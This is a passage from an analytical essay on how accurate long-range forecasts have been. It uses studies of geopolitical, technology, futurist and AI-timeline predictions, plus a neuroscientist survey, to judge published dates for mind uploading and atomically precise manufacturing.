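Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear proliferation is so technical that an informed outsider will miss important details, and that the generalists overestimated how easily a country can build a bomb. Border disputes need less technical knowledge. Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when events have regular causes, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Borders change for too many different reasons, while a nuclear weapons programme has a fairly short list of requirements.

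If this is right, specialists in brain emulation or atomically precise manufacturing may have little advantage in predicting dates. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, so a nuclear specialist knew what a country needed to build them and could ask whether it had the means and the motive. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for an emulation or an assembler.

Poast also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so events never tested the forecast. Poast is too generous when he treats the unmet condition as a reason to call it quite accurate. Forecasts about uploading that begin "if researchers can infer function from structure" may go untested for the same reason.

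### The forecasts that have not come due

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For 25 years, specialists gave an average chance of 11% and generalists gave 18%. Their averages were closer for 50 years, at 29% and 30%, and for 100 years, at 40% and 42%. The 50-year period ends in 2047 and the 100-year period in 2097. Even then, one outcome can't show whether 30% was a good estimate.

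Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to longer horizons. On these curves, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50% just after fifty years, while specialists' proliferation forecasts still beat that standard after a century. But three horizons are very few to fit a curve to, and 50% is an undemanding standard for rare events. Someone who knew nothing about the countries and always predicted no change would have beaten it at all three horizons.

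### How often technology forecasts came true

Technology forecasts are closer in subject to uploading than forecasts about borders are, but they seldom included probabilities, so researchers have mostly counted how many came true.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding work of professional futurism. Open Philanthropy describes its list of 100 technology predictions as perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. Albright (2002) assessed the list and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends.

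In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published in the 1990s or 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

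Kott and Perconti conclude that long-term technology forecasts "can be quite accurate". Their score depends heavily on how they coded the forecasts, though.

The assessors left out statements too vague to assess and gave partial credit for partial success. They counted a technology as available if a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. But they also deleted the forecasters' caveats, which sometimes made the scoring harsh. "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020". Some failures were certain from the start because the forecasts contradicted each other. One forecaster expected lasers that could destroy aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles.

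Kott and Perconti also give a higher figure, 89%, for the share of forecasts that pointed to active research with significant progress. This test is too easy for a forecast with a date. A 1990s prediction that mind uploading would exist by 2020 could arguably pass it, because researchers are working on brain emulation and have made progress. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived but that no one in their sample had predicted, an omission they call a profound limitation.

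They contrast their result with a much worse one from Fye and colleagues (2013), who scored forecasts that gave a year for a technological event. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues removed the few forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

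Different scoring rules explain part of the gap between 14% and 76%. If a technology arrives ten years before the predicted date, Kott and Perconti count the forecast as correct because the technology exists by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count the same forecast as a failure unless it was made more than 33 years before the predicted date. Their rule is more relevant to someone who wants to know when uploading will arrive.

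### Why longer forecasts did not score worse

Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study from members of the same research group. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts all looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. The team could verify only 435 of them. It judged these by the same 30% rule, except where a forecast gave its own range of dates, and about 35% succeeded.

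| Horizon | Verified forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The rule gives longer forecasts more room for error. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Steady success rates therefore suggest that the typical error in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. That is somewhat faster than Farmer and Lafond's formula implies for technologies with steady trends, but much slower than the growth that would make a fifty-year date useless. At fifty years the rule would allow an error of 15 years each way, so a forecast of 2076 for uploading would count as a success if uploading arrived at any time from 2061 to 2091.

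Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models and similar methods 38%, and those from expert opinion only 16%. The expert forecasts came almost entirely from one document, the 1964 study that contained the vague prediction about data storage, so their low score may reflect that group of experts rather than expert opinion as a method.

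The choice of documents may affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 37% of the time, more than double the rate Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years, though the two studies used nearly the same scoring rule.

Forecasts are also hard to score when they need interpretation, and about 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least a moderate amount. One forecast from 1964 said that armies would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the time came to check.

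Mullins reports that forecasts at every horizon did better than uninformed guesses. This result depends on how the study modeled those guesses, and Muehlhauser did not find the model convincing.

For comparison, Kott and Perconti also cite a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

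| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 on technology | 33 years | Correct by 2000 | About 80% in computing and communication, under about 50% elsewhere |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 years | Correct prediction of whether it would happen | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | Up to 10 years; 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | About 38%; 14% |
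| Mullins | 435 on many subjects | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon, or in the stated range | About 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 years | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Writers who speculate freely about the future make forecasts closer to the subject of uploading than planners' population forecasts are. Two people examined such writers' track records and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

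*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* answers critics who doubted Karnofsky's long-range claims about AI on the grounds that past futurists had done badly. Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to score nonfiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were well known as the "Big Three" and were famous for their stories rather than for successful forecasts. The results cover predictions at least thirty years ahead.

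| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Right among the hardest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents and passages from books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed that Asimov got about half of these non-obvious predictions right. He rated Clarke's record as solid and Heinlein's as poor, and called the three men's combined record "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

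The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, at 10%. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post sharing his essay, presents the essay as a direct challenge to Karnofsky and Arb.

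Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they judged different people. Luu's list includes several who built careers on bold predictions, which may select for boldness over accuracy. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases out of his percentages, but this explains little of the disagreement, since counting them all as failures would lower the three writers' success rates by only three to nine percentage points.

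Kurzweil's record shows how much a futurist's accuracy score can depend on the judge's standards. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, credited him with 86% accuracy, based on a list of 147 predictions. Luu checked the Wikipedia list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky cites other assessments that fall between the two. About half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but among those for 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

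Luu wanted to know which ways of reasoning about the future deserve trust, so he looked at how each person had reached a prediction. He found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and he assumed that the rise would accelerate to more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the true rate at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

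Luu found that more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. This is plausible, but he admits that he picked the accurate ones from memory because he already knew they had done well. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. His score on cautious bets is hard to compare with Asimov's 44% on more adventurous predictions.

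Karnofsky asks only whether futurists did well enough that people shouldn't dismiss all long-range speculation. He argues that critics often confuse overconfidence with ignorance. About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions for 2000 came true. Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, judged the two men grossly overconfident because he took them to be 90–95% sure of each prediction. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks a success rate of 40–50% on interesting questions is still useful.

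That is a reasonable defence of futurists' imagination but a weak one of their dates. Most of the predictions that Arb scored had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the author's average horizon. Only 18 of the resolved predictions were difficult, concerned what technology could do, and had a definite date, and 11 of those were right. Karnofsky also concedes that there is no clear benchmark for calling a record "fine". *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression that futurists judge what will be feasible much better than when it will arrive, and are often too optimistic about timing. Mullins, however, found that long-range forecasts in general were as likely to be too late as too early. A reader therefore can't correct a futurist's date for uploading by adding a fixed number of years.

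### The tests that are missing

None of these researchers scored a large set of probability forecasts made fifty years ahead. Tetlock scored probability forecasts, but only up to 25 years ahead. Some of Asimov's predictions reached fifty years, but he gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was well calibrated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, began an annual review of dated predictions he had made a year earlier about AI, self-driving cars and space travel. They run to 2050, a horizon of 32 years, which is longer than Tetlock's.

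The scored questions also differ from questions about uploading or matter replication because most concern things that already existed at the time, such as populations, borders, computers and nuclear weapons. Forecasters had to say how far these would grow or spread, whereas a forecaster of brain emulation has to say when scientists will learn to do something nobody can yet do, even for a worm. The nearest comparison among the futurists' predictions may be from 1960, when Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. He was wrong, but one failure is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

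Researchers could collect more old forecasts of technologies that depended on discoveries no one had yet made, but they would face all the problems Muehlhauser faced. They could also start a proper test now, with precise questions and stated probabilities. Its fifty-year forecasts could be scored in 2076, twelve years after the median date for brain emulation in Sandberg's model.

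## The dates experts have given and how far to trust them

Most of the published dates for mind uploading and matter replication fall between 2040 and 2125. They come from science-fiction writers, a telephone company's futurists and working neuroscientists, and few of these forecasters stated how sure they were. None of the dates has passed yet, but readers can judge them by how they were chosen and how similar predictions, especially those about AI, have turned out.

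### The published dates

Ian Pearson, a "futurologist" at British Telecom, expected people to be able to download everything in their brains to a computer by 2050, according to Elon University's *Forward 150*, a timeline of predictions made in 2006 or earlier. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* reports that British Telecom's futurists expected artificial brains by 2040.

Other people date uploading indirectly, by predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, describes researchers at the MIT Media Lab who believed that the first superhuman AI could develop uploading immediately, so they only had to live until it arrived. They called its arrival the Singularity, and Kelly puts the average predicted date at 2040. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the Singularity, has repeatedly predicted that by 2029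 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince a judge that it is human. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes this as a good example of a prediction that anyone can check.

Neuroscientists tend to give later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and the median date for emulating a human brain was 2125.

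The best-known date for matter replication is Arthur C. Clarke's. In a list of future events he wrote for Reader's Digest in 2001, reprinted in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, he predicted that in 2040 a "Universal Replicator" would make any object from raw materials, including diamonds and gourmet meals from dirt. Kurzweil published a slightly different version of the list, with the same date, in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*. The broadcaster James Burke also chose 2040, in a 2013 essay that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, discussed on its website. Burke imagined people receiving kits for a "nano-fabricator" that could copy itself.

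| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | By 2006 | People can download a brain's contents to a computer | 2050 |
| Singularity predictions that Kelly cites | By 2007 | Superhuman AI, which could then develop uploading | 2040 on average |
| Sandberg's model | 2014 | Whole brain emulation | 2064 (median, if it ever arrives) |
| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Emulation of one human brain | 2125 (median) |
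| Clarke | 2001 | Universal replicator | 2040 |
| Burke | 2013 | Self-copying nano-fabricator | 2040, with one for everybody by 2042 |

The year 2040 appears three times in the table, and it was also British Telecom's date for artificial brains. This agreement is weak evidence for the date, because futurists read each other's work and favor round numbers.

Readers can also judge a prediction by the others published with it. British Telecom's Technology Timeline, which Pearson compiled with Ian Neild in 2005, includes an "immortality chip" that lets people move into cyberspace. According to Elon University, it also includes time travel for humans, and faster-than-light travel by 2100. A reader who dismisses those two predictions needs a separate reason to believe the one about the chip.

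Many of the events on Clarke's list should have happened by now. He expected clean power from low-temperature nuclear reactions in 2002, the last coal mine to close in 2006 and humans to land on Mars in 2021. The most relevant failure is his prediction of "complete control of matter at the atomic level" in 2015, since a universal replicator would need that control. Eleven years after that date, the CBN team's largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. Clarke did warn readers that he was only outlining "possible futures" and believed the events on his list *could* happen. His dated predictions are therefore closer to claims about what is possible than to forecasts.

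Burke's forecast is reasonable about how fast the machines would spread, but its starting date is unsupported. Going from one machine to one for everybody on Earth in two years takes about 33 doublings, so each machine would have to copy itself about every three weeks, which is slow compared with the few hours that Drexler calculated. But the Foresight Institute describes the starting date of 2040 as an assumption, and the whole forecast depends on it.

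### The survey of neuroscientists

The 2024 survey is the most useful source of dates for uploading because many people answered the same question and said how confident they were. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. They also emailed people whose abstracts appeared in the 2022 to 2024 booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

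| Group | Working email addresses | Replies | Response rate | Finished the survey | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the replies came from people connected with one conference. Only 230 people finished the survey, and the questions about dates were near the end, so the medians may be based on far fewer than 312 answers. The low response rates could also bias the results, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people keen on uploading had no special reason to reply.

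The survey counted something as an emulation only if it copied the brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one worm, and did the same for mice and humans.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
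|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each figure is the median of the years respondents chose from a fixed list. The list ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected 2112 or 2135 would have had to round to 2125, and someone who expected 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The human dates are therefore much less exact than they look, and the last one may be too early.

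The median respondent gives human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, a 50% chance by 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. That 125-year range fits the weak thesis that a realistic distribution is a century or more wide. The dates also imply that the yearly chance of success, if it hasn't happened yet, will rise from about 0.2% between 2025 and 2075 to about 1.2% between 2075 and 2125, and about 2.1% between 2125 and 2200.

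Respondents don't seem to have based their dates on the number of neurons. A mouse has over 200,000 times as many neurons as the worm, yet the median date for a mouse is only 20 years later. A human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, and the median date for a human is 60 years after that. Respondents may have been thinking about the absolute cost of emulating a human brain, or about how little of a human brain researchers can record.

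The dates are hard to reconcile with some of the survey's other answers. Respondents gave a median probability of 62% that an animal could, even in theory, be emulated accurately enough to reproduce its memories, given a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. Without recordings from that animal, the median was 40%. If the chance that this is possible in theory is only 62%, a 90% chance of a human emulation by 2200 looks too high. Part of the conflict may come from the survey's list of years, which had no option between 2200 and "Never". Some respondents may also have been imagining a different method.

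A median can also hide deep disagreement. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely a well-preserved brain is to keep enough information for someone to decode at least some of its memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few respondents held a view near the median. Respondents' guesses about what others would say closely tracked their own estimates, which suggests that many didn't realise how divided their field was. Self-rated experts on memory, brain preservation or neural modelling did not answer this question significantly differently from other respondents.

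Some respondents added comments, and a few described their answers as "wild speculation".

The preprint of *What are memories made of?* discloses that CryoDAO, which funds research on preserving bodies and brains, paid for the study. One author runs a company that preserves people after death, and another works for a non-profit that preserves brains. These interests would give them a reason to hope for early dates, but the survey's median date for a human, 2125, is 61 years later than Sandberg's. The main reason for caution about 2125 is that respondents were guessing about something nobody has done.

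### What happened to dates for AI

Human-level AI is a better comparison for uploading than borders or populations, because people began giving dates for it long before anyone knew how to build it. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the middle of a range or the median answer of a survey. A survey of dozens of experts could therefore count no more than one journalist's prediction. The resulting dates often differed by more than fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which included 34 of the 95 dates.

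A forecaster who names a date about twenty years away can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala report this explanation but consider the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the cluster. The pattern also appears in other fields, though. The Engineer compared British Telecom's timeline with Clarke's 1958 chart and found that both put fusion power about 40 years after their starting dates.

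The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of on a model or argument. Kurzweil and Brooks appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for only some of their predictions. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

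Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. The specialists in general intelligence gave dates much like the futurists' dates, while other AI researchers were more cautious. This doesn't show which group knew more. People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it, so the specialists may have been optimistic before they became experts. The same could be true of the few hundred people who work on brain emulation, which is one reason to value a survey of neuroscientists who mostly work on something else.

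Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others, and suggested that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The comparison is weaker than it seems because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failures, and many of those had to have short or medium horizons. A prediction made in 1990 for 2090 might be just as wrong, but it couldn't be counted yet.

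### Salvation within a lifetime

Kelly suggests that forecasters may also err by expecting the technology to arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who later described the talk in a book, the years matched for every one of them.

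Maes didn't publish the talk or keep her data, so nobody can check the result. Kelly and a researcher repeated the exercise with the Singularity predictions they could find. In half of them, the Singularity would arrive within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. Kelly nevertheless proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which is that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar hope.

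Kelly's evidence for the law is poor. The law requires most predictions to fit, but only half do, and he makes fitting easier by assuming that everyone lives to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower version, that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Those 12 may have nothing to do with a fear of dying. A 60-year-old who always predicts AI in twenty years will name a date near the end of his life, and so will one who has good evidence for that date.

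This test rules out a strong tendency to choose the year of one's death, but it doesn't test Kelly's broader claim about dates any time before death. The dates for uploading and replication give that claim mixed support. Clarke, born in December 1917, would have been 122 at the date he predicted for the replicator. Few of the neuroscientists who answered the 2024 survey can expect to be alive in 2125. Older respondents also gave slightly lower chances that a preserved brain would keep its memories, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of death made people hopeful. But Maes was talking about people who counted on being uploaded, and most neuroscientists presumably don't.

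Kelly also suggests that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place the future they can imagine before then. If he is right, even forecasters with no wish to be uploaded could give dates that are too early. But a forecaster's motive for choosing a date doesn't show that the date is wrong, and sceptics could have motives too.

### When expert judgement can be trusted

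Armstrong and Sotala drew on research by psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, to list the conditions in which experts do well. Most importantly, experts become good at judging when they soon find out whether each guess was right, and their performance drops sharply when this feedback is slow or missing. It also helps if experts face the same kind of problem repeatedly, can break it into parts, and agree about what they are looking at.

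| Condition | Dating a human upload | Dating a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | None on the final date; some from animal models and mapping costs | None on the final date; some from experiments that place atoms |
| Repeated task | The first upload happens once | The first nanofactory happens once |
| Problem divides into parts | Yes, although nobody knows how long some parts will take | Only roughly, because there is no agreed design |
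| Experts agree about the problem | No agreement on how much detail a model needs | No agreement on whether a general-purpose assembler is possible |
| Objective analysis | Possible for scanning, tracing and computing | Possible for particular reactions and devices |

Expert forecasts are unreliable for both technologies, and even less reliable for matter replication. A neuroscientist may be excellent at predicting how a neuron will respond because she can test her prediction the same afternoon, but that gives her little practice at predicting events a century away.

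Experts can get feedback on part of their forecast by predicting results they can check sooner. Instead of naming a year for a human emulation, a forecaster could predict the cost of mapping a neuron in 2028, or how accurately researchers will be able to predict a zebrafish's recorded brain activity from its wiring. Armstrong and Sotala also recommend that experts write down their criteria and put them into a simple model, because such models often outperform the experts who designed them. Sandberg's model of brain emulation is an example of this approach.

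Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from work and money. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala think the case for brain emulation is one of the few that convincingly treat a path to AI as grind. They are right about scanning, tracing and computing, but the case is much less convincing for working out what a neuron does from its structure.

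### Experts who expected too little progress

So far the failed dates have mostly been too early, but experts have also made the opposite mistake and expected developments too late, as a 2022 experiment shows. Between June and October, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in these subjects and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

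Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
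| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result about a 2.3% chance, and it happened within three years. Both groups clearly underestimated how fast language models would improve. A single surprise like the Olympiad result could be bad luck, though, and the four results aren't independent, because better language models improved performance on all of them.

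The same people expected too much from climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were too high by factors of about 60 and 32.

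In all these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who saw only the AI results might have concluded that experts understand technology better than generalists or, from the climate technology results alone, that experts are too enthusiastic about their own subjects. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

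Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but failed to beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some reason to prefer the neuroscientists' median date for uploading to any one person's. The reason is limited because a median removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't help when nearly everyone underestimates AI.

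Choosing forecasters by their records doesn't solve the problem either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found almost no relationship. The most accurate forecasters for 2025 had no distinctive view of the next 75 years, so readers can't use their success to choose a long-range view.

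Clarke was wrong in both directions about spaceflight, his own specialty. In 1951 he suggested a mission to the Moon in 1978 and thought this wildly optimistic, but astronauts landed there in 1969. In 1971 he predicted that people would reach Mars in 1994, and nobody has been there yet. He seems to have underestimated a programme that was about to receive enormous funding, and then to have assumed that its pace would last.

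Armstrong and Sotala advised dramatically increasing the uncertainty in dates for AI. For uploading and replication, that means allowing for arrivals well before 2075 as well as long after 2200. Moving all the dates in one direction wouldn't correct them, because the tournament's errors went both ways and are no clear guide to which is more likely here. The software measured in the AI tests improved faster than expected, while hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, which have to be paid for and built, improved more slowly than expected. Brain emulation needs both tracing software and rooms full of microscopes, and a nanofactory would need a great deal of equipment that nobody has designed.

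## Whether future discoveries can be predicted at all

Mind uploading and matter replication both depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Past forecasters may have done badly partly because they were biased or short of data, but some thinkers suspect a deeper reason, that nobody can foresee a discovery. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he could prove something close to this by logic alone.

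### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict history from scientific laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline of the argument. Its core is three statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
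3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Statement 1 is easy to accept, and it applies even more clearly to new technologies than to history in general. Emulating a person's brain requires a way to infer what neurons do from their structure, and a nanofactory requires reactions that chemists haven't yet found.

The argument depends mostly on statement 2. Popper defends it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a forecaster predicts that neuroscientists will discover a rule in 2060 for working out a neuron's behaviour from its shape, then states the rule correctly and gives good grounds for it. The forecaster has already made the discovery, so nobody can make it in 2060. Predicting the full content of a future discovery is therefore contradictory.

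Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that statement 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but that doesn't prove there will be any such knowledge. A professor who tells his students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to is right, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. This is a fair objection to a proof about all of history, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict when the first upload will happen, because neuroscientists already have a list of questions they can't answer.

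Popper's contradiction doesn't arise, though, when a forecast gives only the date of a discovery, because "somebody will find the rule by 2060" doesn't contain the rule. Mises Wire mentions that people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Forecasters can also predict a rate of progress without knowing what will cause it. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels came fairly close to the actual cost in 2023, although their formula contains no information about the inventions that made panels cheaper.

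Extending Popper's argument to dates requires a further assumption about how research works, that the time a discovery takes depends on its content. This is often true. A complicated rule usually takes longer to find than a simple one, and nobody knows how complicated a rule is before finding it. The extended argument is strong for the missing rule about neurons, because everything depends on one discovery. It is weak for the cost of scanning a brain, because that trend comes from hundreds of small improvements whose surprises partly cancel out.

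Popper accepted that people can predict what will happen under stated conditions, so his argument does not rule out every forecast.

### Mountains in fog

Aaronson has similar doubts, based on his experience as a researcher. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he explains that people in theoretical computer science can often state a problem clearly and know exactly what would solve it, yet have no idea how to begin. He compares such problems to mountains in fog. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and even the greatest of them couldn't usefully estimate how far they were from a proof while they were working on it. Aaronson suggests looking for an easier question that people would have to answer first.

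Only part of the progress needed for mind uploading is unpredictable. Researchers can estimate how much brain mapping remains, but not how far they are from inferring a neuron's function from its structure. How to emulate a worm is an easier question of the kind Aaronson recommends, but biologists still haven't answered it.

Michael Vassar, commenting on the essay, denied that nanotechnology is in fog. He described it as the culmination of precision machining and said that the physicist Richard Feynman had seen where it would end about fifty years earlier. On this view, only a series of engineering problems remains. Vassar is right that people can clearly describe the goal of putting every atom where a design requires it. But precision is only one measure of how far away that goal is, and nobody knows how long it will take to place atoms on a useful scale or in most of the materials a factory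 would need.

Aaronson also warns that a distant goal may turn out to be the wrong one, and gives uploading as an example. He doesn't claim to know what discovery could make uploading look foolish, but he thinks the lack of a good objection today means less the further ahead one looks. He says the same of quantum computers, his own subject.

Neuroscientists might learn, for example, that memories depend on molecular details that disappear before anyone can scan them. Or doctors might extend healthy life so far that few people would want to be uploaded. In matter replication, the goal has already changed once, when Drexler replaced his self-copying assembler with a factory, so any date predicted for the assembler in 1986 was for a machine he later abandoned.

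Fog is a reason to widen a forecast's range of dates, while the risk of a wrong goal is a reason to raise the estimated chance that the technology never arrives. Neither supports Aaronson's guess that human-level AI is many centuries or millennia away. Vassar pointed out that this guess comes close to contradicting the warning about wrong goals, since people are unlikely to spend millennia pursuing a goal that will probably prove mistaken.

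### What exploratory engineering can establish

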